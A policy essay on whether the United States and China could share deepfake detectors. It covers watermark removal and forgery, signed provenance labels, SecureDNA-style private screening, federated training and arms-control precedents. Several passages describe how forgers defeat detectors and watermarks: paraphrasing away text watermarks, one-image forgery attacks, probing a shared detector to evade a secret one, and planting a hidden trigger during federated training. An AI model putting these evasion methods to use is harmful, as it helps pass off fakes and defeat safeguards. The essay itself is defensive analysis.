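The text version seems much more fragile. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested SynthID's text watermark as implemented in MarkLLM, a toolkit for comparing watermarking schemes. The detector found the watermark in only 20% of the watermarked texts, and paraphrasing removed it from 58 of the 59 texts where it had been found. Google's own version might do better, but a court or a foreign ministry couldn't rely on results like these.

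Keeping the key secret isn't enough to protect some image watermarks, because attackers can remove or copy them without it. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) reports that a removal attack reduced the AUC of four research schemes to below 0.1, far worse than guessing. A forgery attack that used a single watermarked image made the detector accept unmarked images as marked, with an AUC of nearly 1.0. Jia and colleagues describe a similar result for another family of image generators, where one marked image could be enough to remove or imitate the watermark without the model's weights or any secret key. Neither source reports that these attacks work on SynthID.

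### Watermarks that anyone can check

A digital signature uses two keys. The owner signs with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature but not to make one. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) hid such a signature in the words a text generator chose. Their detector contains no secrets, and they proved that nobody can forge the watermark without the private key.

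This would suit two countries that distrust each other, because neither would have to trust a host to run the detector. A Chinese ministry could check a document on its own computers without showing it to an American company, and the company could publish the detector without helping anyone forge its mark.

Signatures are hard to fit in text because they normally take hundreds of bits. They also normally fail if a single bit changes, whereas a useful watermark has to survive editing. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* cites a study that found that robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable watermarks are possible in principle but not yet practical. Gowal and colleagues would like SynthID to support public checking with signatures, but list it as future work.

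Publicly checkable watermarks are also better protected against forgery than against removal. *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) uses one neural network to add the watermark and another to detect it, so that people who have the detector can't easily work out how to add the mark. But according to the paper, anyone with the detector could easily remove the watermark through repeated trials. Because they could run the detector privately, no host could set a daily limit or notice the attempts.

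How much protection a watermark needs depends on who will check it. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines a weaker and a stronger guarantee against forgery. The weaker one holds against forgers who can submit texts and see the verdicts, which is enough for a hosted service. Rival governments that want to do their own checking need the stronger one, which holds against forgers who have the checking key.

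### Signed records and compulsory labels

Provenance records also let people check a file without a deepfake detector. The main international standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program records where the file came from and what happened to it, computes a fingerprint of the file and its record, and signs the result with a private key. A viewer's software checks the signature and whether a trusted list includes the certificate authority, the organisation that vouches for the signer's identity. The record reveals nothing about anyone's detector, but it can reveal when and where somebody made the file, and sometimes that person's identity.

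C2PA is voluntary, whereas China has made labelling compulsory. Rules that took effect on 1 September 2025 require explicit labels that users can notice and implicit ones in a file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with it. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* explains that a national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies how to embed the metadata in different file formats. The rules apply to AI services, app stores and the platforms that distribute content. Companies including DeepSeek and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, have introduced measures to comply, according to Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025).

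Dong Ting wants each country's tools to read the other's labels. Part of this is easy, because software could translate between the Chinese label and Digital Source Type, a metadata field that C2PA has adopted and that Google, Meta and others use to mark AI-generated images. Software could also write both into the same file. One obstacle is that the Chinese rules also call for content identifiers. IPTC, which maintains the Digital Source Type field, wrote in *China and Spain introduce AI generated content labelling requirements* that it was unclear which identifiers to use, and that the world has no common system for numbering individual pieces of content.

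Agreeing on whom to trust would be harder. A Chinese platform may be able to read an American label, but it has to recognise the signature to know who wrote it. Google warns that Gemini may not trust credentials from products that aren't on C2PA's approved list. Chinese companies would need to get their products onto that list, or C2PA would have to recognise a Chinese list, and China's regulators would have to accept American signatures in return. The two countries might also argue over whose format to adopt, because governments and companies sometimes use international standards to help their own side, as Bucknall and colleagues point out.

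The labels also have to stay attached when files are shared, but social media platforms often strip metadata from uploaded files. China's rules require platforms to preserve labels, according to AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), but C2PA can't force an American platform to do so.

Even if all this worked, neither system would catch a government that didn't want to label its fakes. China forbids tampering with labels, but a propaganda unit in either country could remove the metadata by taking a screenshot, or run its own copy of a generator with labelling and watermarking switched off. NIST notes that people who have the source code for running a model can usually disable watermarking without retraining the model.

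A government could also attach a false record. A signature shows only that the signer vouched for the record, not that it is true. A state with influence over a camera maker could have a deepfake signed as original footage, and each country would have to consider that risk before adding the other's companies to its list.

### How SecureDNA hides both sides' secrets

Chinese, American and European researchers have already built a system that lets two parties compare secrets without showing them to each other. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, which checks orders for custom-made DNA because somebody could order parts of a dangerous virus. The order may be a trade secret, so the customer doesn't want the screener to read it. The screener doesn't want to publish its list of hazards, because the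 list would show people what to order and how to avoid getting caught.

The designers came from institutions including MIT, Aarhus University in Denmark, Israel's Weizmann Institute, and Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities in China. They accepted no government money, to stay neutral.

SecureDNA uses hashes, which are scrambled codes that a program computes from data. The same data always gives the same code, and nobody can run the calculation backwards. But plain hashes wouldn't hide an order, because someone could hash the sequences of known viruses and look for the same codes. SecureDNA therefore mixes in a secret key that neither the DNA company nor the hazard database holds. An order goes through these steps:

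1. The DNA company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 letters long.
2. It disguises each piece with a random number and sends the result to a group of key servers.
3. The key servers apply the secret key to the disguised piece and send it back.
4. The company's software removes the random number, which leaves the hash that the key would have given for the original piece.
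5. It sends the hashes to the database, which holds hashes of the hazards made with the same key and looks for exact matches.
6. The database accepts the order, raises an alert or denies the order. It also returns a signed, dated statement of which version of the list it used.

Ordinary multiplication shows how the disguise works. Suppose the piece is the number 7 and the random number is 3. The company multiplies them and sends 21 to the key servers, which multiply it by their key, 10, and return 210. The company divides by 3 and gets 70, which is 7 × 10. The key servers saw only 21, so they can't tell that the piece was 7. In this example the company could find the key by dividing 70 by 7, but the real system uses a calculation that nobody can practically undo.

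A single key server would be a tempting target, so SecureDNA splits the key into shares. With five servers, for example, any three can process a piece together, but the shares on any two reveal nothing about the key. The system regularly changes the shares, so an intruder would have to break into three servers before the shares next changed. The same arrangement could suit two rival states. If two servers were in the United States, two in China and one in Switzerland, neither government could recover the key from its own servers.

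| Party | What it learns if everyone follows the rules | What it could do if dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| DNA company | Whether the order matches a hazard | Probe the list with extra queries, up to a limit |
| Key servers | Nothing about the order or the list | With enough servers acting together, work out both |
| Database | The order's length, whether pieces recur in other orders, and which hidden entries matched | Publish the hashes, but not decode them without the key servers |

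Baum and colleagues tried the system on 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made. It denied 0.41% of the genes, and all of those came from something closely related to a listed hazard. But all the hazards in the database were public, so the trial didn't show how well the system would protect a secret list.

### Why a deepfake detector is harder to hide

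SecureDNA works because its designers found a way to recognize hazards by searching for exact matches. If one letter of a DNA sequence changes, its hash changes completely, so the list has to include harmful variants as well as the original sequences. The designers computed many of these variants in advance.

Nobody can make such a list of future deepfakes. A detector is useful because it can judge a new video by how closely the video resembles earlier fakes, and hashing destroys that resemblance. Other cryptographic methods can run a neural network on hidden data, but they make the calculation much slower, and a detector may have to process thousands of frames.

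A host that couldn't see the videos couldn't notice bursts of near-identical uploads, so it would have to rely on limiting queries. Users would still get a verdict on each query, so a patient forger could learn from trial and error.

DNA screening may eventually run into the same problem as deepfake detection. Baum and colleagues expect AI tools to design more new versions of dangerous proteins than any list could cover.

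A private list would still be useful for fakes that somebody has already exposed. The United States and China could each keep a hidden list of confirmed fakes and let the other check whether a particular clip was on it. Technology companies already exchange fingerprints of known harmful images, according to NIST. An exact match would fail if a platform had compressed the clip, so the lists would need fingerprints that change little when the file does. But unrelated clips can have similar fingerprints, and Gowal and colleagues found that such false matches become more common as a database grows. Each match would also reveal to one government that the other had noticed the same fake, but nothing about the rest of the list.

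### Training together without pooling data

Two laboratories can also train a detector together without sharing their videos, a method called federated learning. *FedForgery* (2022) applied it to detecting fake faces. Each participant trains a copy of the detector on its own data and sends the adjusted weights to a central server. The server combines the weights and sends back a new version, and the participants repeat the process. Since no faces or voices cross a border, this could avoid some difficulties with both countries' data laws.

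The resulting detector may be worse than one trained on pooled data. Liu, Dang and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Face Forgery Detection Learning with Personalized Representation*, found that simple federated learning generalised poorly when the participants had different kinds of fakes, as American and Chinese laboratories probably would. They addressed this by adapting the detector to each participant. *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (2026) warns that combining the weights can also change which features a detector relies on. This could make its heat maps, which show analysts the parts of a face that looked fake, less trustworthy.

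Federated learning hides the training data but reveals the detector, which is the bigger problem for rival states. Every participant needs the current weights to train, so each government could get the access that helps a forger most.

The training data isn't completely hidden either. *Deep Learning for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2021), a survey of ways to stop people from fooling face-recognition systems, found that existing federated methods usually protected the data but didn't address privacy risks from the model itself. If a new version of the detector suddenly gets better at recognising fakes from one generator, a participant can guess that someone else has collected examples of its output.

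Combining the weights offers little protection when only two laboratories take part. Suppose the server averages one adjustment from each country. If the American laboratory sent 3 and the average is 5, it can work out that the Chinese laboratory sent 7. With dozens of participants, it could work out only the total of everyone else's adjustments.

Keeping each participant's training data local also makes sabotage harder to catch. A participant could train its copy of the detector to respond to a hidden trigger like those Yuan and colleagues tested, and its partner would have no right to inspect the images used to plant the trigger.

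## Keeping advanced detectors national and building lower-stakes ones together

The United States and China could each keep their advanced detectors secret, for cases where a mistake could affect a war, an election or a crisis, while researchers from both countries built lower-stakes detectors together for problems such as fraud. Banks and police forces would get better tools, and neither military would have to reveal which fakes it can recognise. But this split fails if forgers can use the shared detectors to evade the secret ones, or if nobody can say which cases are high-stakes and which are not.

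### Who has proposed which part

No one seems to have published the whole proposal. Its parts come from people who were mostly working on other problems.

Leibowicz and colleagues proposed matching a detector's strength to the stakes. They recommend "goldilocks exposure", or sharing enough to keep defenders up to date but not so much that forgers can study the best detectors. A few trusted developers would share the most powerful trained models. Civil-society groups would get weaker versions as a service, with limits on queries. A suspicious video would go first to a weak detector, then to stronger ones if it could do enough harm. The strongest detectors would handle statistical work that gives forgers no feedback and "nation-shaking" media, meaning content that could alter millions of lives.

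These tiers sort users by how much they are trusted, not by country. The United States and China don't trust the same people, so each would need its own top tier, and they could share only the lower one.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2024) records the views of American and Chinese former officials, academics and company staff who met unofficially. They favoured collaboration in areas that don't clearly touch on national security, such as climate change, agriculture and health care. They didn't mention deepfake detection, but they wanted the official talks on AI and national security to cover the watermarking of AI-generated text and images.

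A year later, the same dialogue again favoured less sensitive areas, but its list of topics no longer included watermarking. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) suggests that the two countries make their AI testing methods compatible instead of adopting uniform standards. It also proposes sorting export-controlled goods into civilian and military classes, so that officials define national security narrowly.

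Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University comes closer to applying such a line to deepfakes. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), Sun urges the two countries to cooperate as far as they can in "less sensitive areas" and counts deepfakes among the non-military risks they share. On military matters, Sun would build on principles the governments already accept rather than rush into technical cooperation. This implies something like the split, but Sun doesn't discuss detectors or say how to handle a deepfake of a general.

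Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, give nearly the opposite advice. Writing for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, they suggest that official talks focus on military AI, because the Trump administration doesn't want to burden companies with rules. The two positions are compatible because governments can discuss rules for military AI without exchanging software, and scientists can build a fraud detector without regulating anyone.

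Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can share verification methods and protocols more easily than evaluations. Verification, which includes watermarks and provenance records, means checking a claim that somebody has already made, such as that a certain company's generator produced an image. The two sides can restrict the check to facts they both know. Protocols mostly record knowledge they both have. But evaluations produce new information, such as how well a model performs a dangerous task, and the techniques that bring out its best performance may also improve the model. A precise score can also guide someone who wants to build a dangerous system.

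A deepfake detector resembles that last example, because a forger can use its score to see how close a fake is to passing. By this reasoning, labels and reporting rules are fairly safe to share, while detectors are riskier, even if their only purpose is to catch fraud.

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) offers the most usable test of what to share. It advises American and Chinese experts discussing how to stop dangerous AI from spreading to third countries to stick to measures that are no easier to get around once someone knows them in detail. Norms about what to publish pass this test, but details of how a company guards its model weights may not. In detection, label formats and definitions pass, but a trained detector fails whatever its purpose. Sharing even a lower-stakes detector therefore carries some risk, and the case for doing so has to be that states lose little if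 forgers beat it and that victims gain more in the meantime.

### Six uses, and where each belongs

Whether to share depends on who the forger is, what a partner would learn, and who suffers if the two countries keep their tools separate. The table applies these questions to six uses.

| Use | Likely forger | What sharing reveals | What withholding costs | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
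| Voice-clone fraud | Criminal gangs | Which cloning tools the detector misses | More stolen savings, especially where detectors know the language poorly | Build together, but don't publish the weights |
| Sexual-abuse imagery | People using ready-made apps | Little about either state, but a lot about victims if images cross borders | Images circulate longer; police waste time | Share designs and fingerprints, not images |
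| Routine labelling | Usually nobody | Formats that are mostly public already | Tools can't read foreign labels | Share fully |
| Test sets | Developers who train for the test | Which fakes each side has collected | Nobody can compare scores | Build together from public generators |
| Fakes of leaders | A rival state, a third state, a speculator or a prankster | What a government can recognise, and how | Hours of confusion in a crisis | Keep detectors national; exchange verdicts and evidence |
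| Battlefield footage | An army or its supporters | Clues to each side's own deception and surveillance | Outsiders have to take a government's word | Keep national |

Voice-clone fraud is the strongest candidate for joint work, because gangs steal from people in both countries. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the two governments have already agreed to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency together. TechCentral's *US, China to coordinate on AI threats* (May 2026) reported that the two governments would also set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful AI models.

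Joint work could also improve the detector. The retrained audio detectors that Chandra and colleagues tested were less accurate on languages other than English. A Chinese laboratory can collect Mandarin and Cantonese recordings and notice when a cloned voice sounds wrong, while an American one can do the same for English and Spanish. Many people in the United States speak Chinese at home, so a better Mandarin detector would protect Americans too.

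**Combating sexual-abuse imagery** depends relatively little on detectors, because a fake nude picture harms the person in it whether or not a program can tell that it is fake. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request, and it covers both real and AI-generated images. After a request, a platform mainly needs to find other copies, which it can do with digital fingerprints.

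Detectors matter more for sexual abuse images of children, because police need to know whether there is a real child to rescue. Wrongly labelling a real image as synthetic could leave that child in danger. Laboratories can't simply exchange examples, since possessing them is a serious crime. But they could share an untrained detector design, let authorised investigators in each country train and test it on evidence they already hold, and compare the results.

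**Routine labelling** is the easiest case for cooperation, because learning how a label works doesn't help a partner pass off an unlabelled fake as real. The ITU has called for international cooperation on technical standards for detection.

Bucknall and colleagues consider test sets fairly safe to build together, but they say joint testing can be riskier because it may give a partner privileged access to the systems being tested. Each laboratory could avoid this by running its own detector in-house and submitting only the answers, though the organisers would still learn which clips the detector missed. To prevent that, a sealed program could mark the answers and release only the total score. Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials of secure environments that also keep the test data private.

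A test can be useful without revealing much of either side's collection. If a detector catches about 80% of fakes, a random sample of 1,000 fakes will usually measure that rate to within 2.5 percentage points. If the organisers used 100 fakes from each of ten publicly available generators, they would get that precision overall and could usually measure the rate for each generator to within about eight points.

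**Fakes of leaders** are different because, as with Dong's consultation window, the government concerned often has better evidence than a detector can provide. Leibowicz and colleagues give the examples of a candidate who was abroad when a video was supposedly filmed, or whose bad shoulder prevents them from raising an arm as high as the video shows. Footage from another angle can also expose a fake. A government can share such evidence without revealing a detection method.

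Some detectors, like the one Hany Farid helped build for Ukraine's president, learn how one person speaks and moves. A leader's staff have the most footage for training such a detector, and they have good reason to keep the detector private, because a forger could learn from its features which mannerisms to copy.

Leibowicz and colleagues conclude that trusted parties can exchange detection results without greatly weakening their detectors. Washington and Beijing don't have that trust, since either could submit its own fakes to see which ones the other's detectors missed. They could reduce the risk by exchanging verdicts only on videos that had already reached a large audience. A propaganda unit would then have to spread a fake widely to test it, and would get only one answer per attempt.

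The case for keeping detectors secret is clearest for battlefield footage when the two countries are on opposite sides, because each army would want to deceive the other. In a war that involves neither of them, secrecy hurts journalists and human-rights investigators, who need to show that genuine footage is genuine. The two governments may not want to lend them their best detectors, and outsiders might not believe a verdict that suited the lending government's allies. Journalists and investigators would have to rely on public detectors, witnesses and other footage, as they do now.

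### Whether the shared detector gives away the secret one

It is doubtful that a country can share one detector and keep another safe if the same people build both in the same way, because attacks transfer best between detectors that are built alike. Leibowicz and colleagues describe their lower tier as weaker versions of the strongest detectors, which suggests a common design. A partner with the weights of a weaker version would have an excellent model for practising attacks on the stronger one. Leibowicz and colleagues would offer the lower tier only as a service, which would let partners use it without giving them the weights.

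Civilian and military laboratories are already hard to separate. A South China Morning Post column notes that the Pentagon develops detection software with private companies, which may also sell to banks and newsrooms. *Cat-and-Mouse* (2025), from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, proposes a project to improve deepfake generation and detection together, partly for national security. A laboratory that did this and also joined a project with Chinese partners would have to keep both its fakes and its detectors out of the shared work.

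The shared detector also helps a forger who only sorts finished fakes and releases those that pass, if the secret detector makes some of the same mistakes. The size of the risk depends on how far the mistakes overlap:

share of released fakes that the advanced detector misses = (share of all fakes that both detectors miss) / (share of all fakes that the shared detector misses)

The table assumes that the advanced detector misses 5% of all fakes, so sorting helps the forger only where the figure is above 5%.

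| The shared detector misses | The advanced detector misses, with independent mistakes | The advanced detector misses, with the greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of all fakes | 5% of released fakes | 100% of released fakes |
| 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |

Sharing a weaker detector is therefore safer for the secret one. So many fakes get past the weaker detector that passing it is little evidence that a fake will get past a better one. But the figures apply to a forger who leaves the fakes unchanged. A forger who has the shared detector's weights can also alter the fakes to fool it, and those alterations can still fool the secret detector even if the shared one has low accuracy.

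Each country can measure the danger before it shares anything. Its laboratory can run the proposed shared detector and the secret one on the same fakes, including fakes altered to fool the shared one, and count how many get past both. If many do, the partners can choose a different base network and training data for the shared detector.

The choice of design can itself reveal information. If the American team rejects one design after another without explanation, the Chinese team may guess that the rejected designs resemble what the Pentagon uses. Guest and Williams describe a similar problem in AI safety: if a company starts testing for a particular danger, others may conclude that its models have become capable of it. The partners could avoid this by agreeing at the start to use only published designs and public pretrained models. A country whose secret detector also relied on one of those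 would have to change that detector or accept the risk.

People carry information between projects too. A researcher who works on both detectors knows which methods failed and which fakes still get through, and may reveal this just by advising colleagues against a method. Using separate teams would help, but both countries have a limited number of specialists.

### Whether a weaker detector is worth having

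Whether a shared detector weak enough to protect the secret one is still useful depends on the consequences of its mistakes. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 calls asking for large transfers, and 100 of the callers are using cloned voices. A detector that catches half the clones and wrongly flags 1% of real callers would stop 50 frauds. The bank would also have to call back 99 honest customers, a small inconvenience given the money saved.

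The same detector would be useless for a video of a president announcing an attack. It misses half of all fakes, so a verdict of "real" would mean little, and a government could not undo a missile strike launched because of a wrong verdict. The best argument for the split is that it accepts less accuracy only for low-stakes uses, which can tolerate weak detectors.

This approach has two limits. A bank won't use the shared detector if it can buy a better one, and the best commercial audio detectors already do fairly well, so joint work has to add something that companies lack, most likely recordings in more languages and early examples of the tools that gangs use. The calculation also assumes that the gang can't test its voices against the detector before using them. To prevent that, the two countries would have to give the detector to vetted banks as a monitored service. Because the detector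 would then be private, the American side would lose the export-control exemption for published research.

### When a case moves from one side to the other

Some deepfakes don't fit neatly into one category. In 2025 an impostor used an AI-generated voice to pose as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to foreign ministers. Fraudsters use the same technique on pensioners, but the targets in this case made it a matter for governments. Similarly, a fraudster's deepfake of a central banker could also start a financial crisis, and someone could use a sexual deepfake of a candidate to influence an election.

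The choice between shared and national detectors should therefore depend on the consequences of the particular item rather than the type of fake. Leibowicz and colleagues would send a video to better detectors once it could do enough harm. Rivals would have to do this quietly, because if an American bank reported a strange recording to the shared service and US officials then withdrew it, the Chinese partners would learn that those officials took it seriously. Each government would do better to run its own detector on copies of whatever it wanted to check and leave the shared case open.

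Moving cases up to the national detectors doesn't stop a state from testing its fakes on the lower-stakes ones. A Chinese or American intelligence service could use a jointly built voice detector to refine a fake phone call from a general, whatever the agreement said about the detector's purpose. The other side would have no practical way to find out, so the overlap between the joint and national detectors matters more than any promise about use.

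Officials may also classify so many detectors as national that none are left to share, because an official who wrongly shares a detector risks more blame than one who wrongly withholds it. Participants in the dialogue run by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations asked both countries to clarify what they mean by national security. The 2025 participants added that the Chinese word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", so a project described as AI safety in English may sound like a security matter in Chinese. An agreement that named specific products, such as a detector for telephone calls to banks, would leave less room for argument than one about "lower-stakes" detection in general.

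### What arms control offers as a model

Nuclear-test monitoring shows that a shared system can work alongside secret ones. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 set up a worldwide network of stations that pick up shock waves and radioactive traces. The network has stations in both the United States and China, although neither country has ratified the treaty, which isn't yet in force. Member states receive the data and decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. They can also use their own satellites and sensors without having to reveal everything these can do. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

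The useful lesson from nuclear test monitoring is to share evidence and let each government reach its own conclusion. The comparison fails, though, because a forger who has a detector can repeatedly test fakes against it in private, while a country can't test whether the monitoring network would detect a nuclear explosion without setting one off and risking detection. Explosions also keep producing the same kinds of signal, so a good station stays useful for decades, whereas new generators can make a deepfake detector out of date within months.

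The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a better model for test sets. American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each to compare ways of estimating its power. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms-control agreements. American and Chinese laboratories could run their own detectors on the same clips. However, a detector's score holds only for the fakes in the test, whereas the power of an explosion is a physical quantity that both sides can measure again.

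The Open Skies Treaty limited camera resolution, deliberately giving its members a weaker tool than some already had. The country being photographed could inspect the aircraft first or even supply its own. American spy satellites took sharper pictures, but Washington couldn't show those to everyone without revealing what the satellites could do, while it could discuss the treaty's photographs openly. A shared detector could be useful in the same way, because officials could cite its result in public while keeping a better detector secret.

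But a forger may well learn how to fool a strong detector by studying a weak one, whereas nobody learns how to hide from a satellite by studying a blurry photograph. Inspectors can also check a camera's resolution before take-off, but they have no comparable way to measure how much a set of weights reveals. The treaty's technical safeguards also didn't protect it from political disputes. The United States left in 2020, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia left the following year.

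The most generous precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

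RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that American and Soviet specialists already knew each other, which made sharing easier, whereas a lack of earlier contact hindered similar help for China and Pakistan. It adds that American officials worried safer weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them closer to launch. A trusted detector could similarly lead a government that used to wait for more evidence to act on the score alone. RAND therefore considers it safer to discuss risk management and incident reporting with China than to share technical methods.

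A lock controls its owner's weapon, so the United States lost nothing if the Soviet locks worked perfectly. But a detector is used on other people's fakes, and each government may have fakes of its own that it wants to go undetected. Watermarking is a closer match for the lock, because a country's companies put the safeguard on their own generators.

Cryptographic standards may be the closest precedent for this split between national and joint work. Bucknall and colleagues note that countries have written them together through the International Organization for Standardization while keeping their own secure systems. But those systems rely on replaceable keys, which most detectors lack.

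### Microsoft's early warnings

The Microsoft Active Protections Program is a more recent example of what can happen to graded sharing after a suspected leak. Since 2008 it has given security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft's software so that they can protect their customers sooner. About 100 companies are members. At least 19 of them are Chinese, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025). Members received the details at least 24 hours before the public. These could include "proof of concept" code, which demonstrates a flaw by exploiting it.

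In July 2025 hackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into more than 400 companies and government agencies, including the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that members of the programme had received warnings about SharePoint on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. It quotes Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro, who thought a member had most likely used the warnings to write the attack.

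Microsoft didn't confirm this. A spokesman told Bloomberg that the company had "multiple working theories on the cause" (republished in Claims Journal, 2025). But that same month, Microsoft stopped giving demonstration code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, as China does. Those members now get a general written description instead, and only when Microsoft releases the fix.

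Microsoft had suspected Chinese members of leaks before. In 2012 it accused one, Hangzhou DPtech, of breaking its confidentiality agreement and exposing a major flaw in Windows. In 2021 it suspected at least two others of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange email software before a worldwide hacking campaign. Microsoft had also let the Chinese government examine its source code since 2003, but told Bloomberg that nobody had visited its viewing centres in China since 2019 and that they had closed.

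The case supports both sides of the argument over sharing. Microsoft kept Chinese companies in the programme for 13 years after the first accusation, presumably because it thought their customers' safety was worth some risk. When it did act, it gave them less detail but didn't expel them all. But Microsoft also says that confidentiality agreements failed at least once. And in 2025 it had to act without publicly establishing that anyone had leaked, because hackers can also find flaws on their own. The owner of a shared detector would face the same uncertainty if fakes suddenly began to get past it.

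Microsoft's remedy would work less well for a detector. A written description of a software flaw does limited harm once customers can install a fix, but a detector's blind spot may have no fix, so it may never be safe to describe. Microsoft could also reduce what it shared because it sent a new warning about each flaw. Once two laboratories both hold a detector's weights, neither can restrict the other to a written description. To keep that option, they would have to host the detector under joint control from the start and agree in advance what each would stop receiving if one of them suspected a leak.
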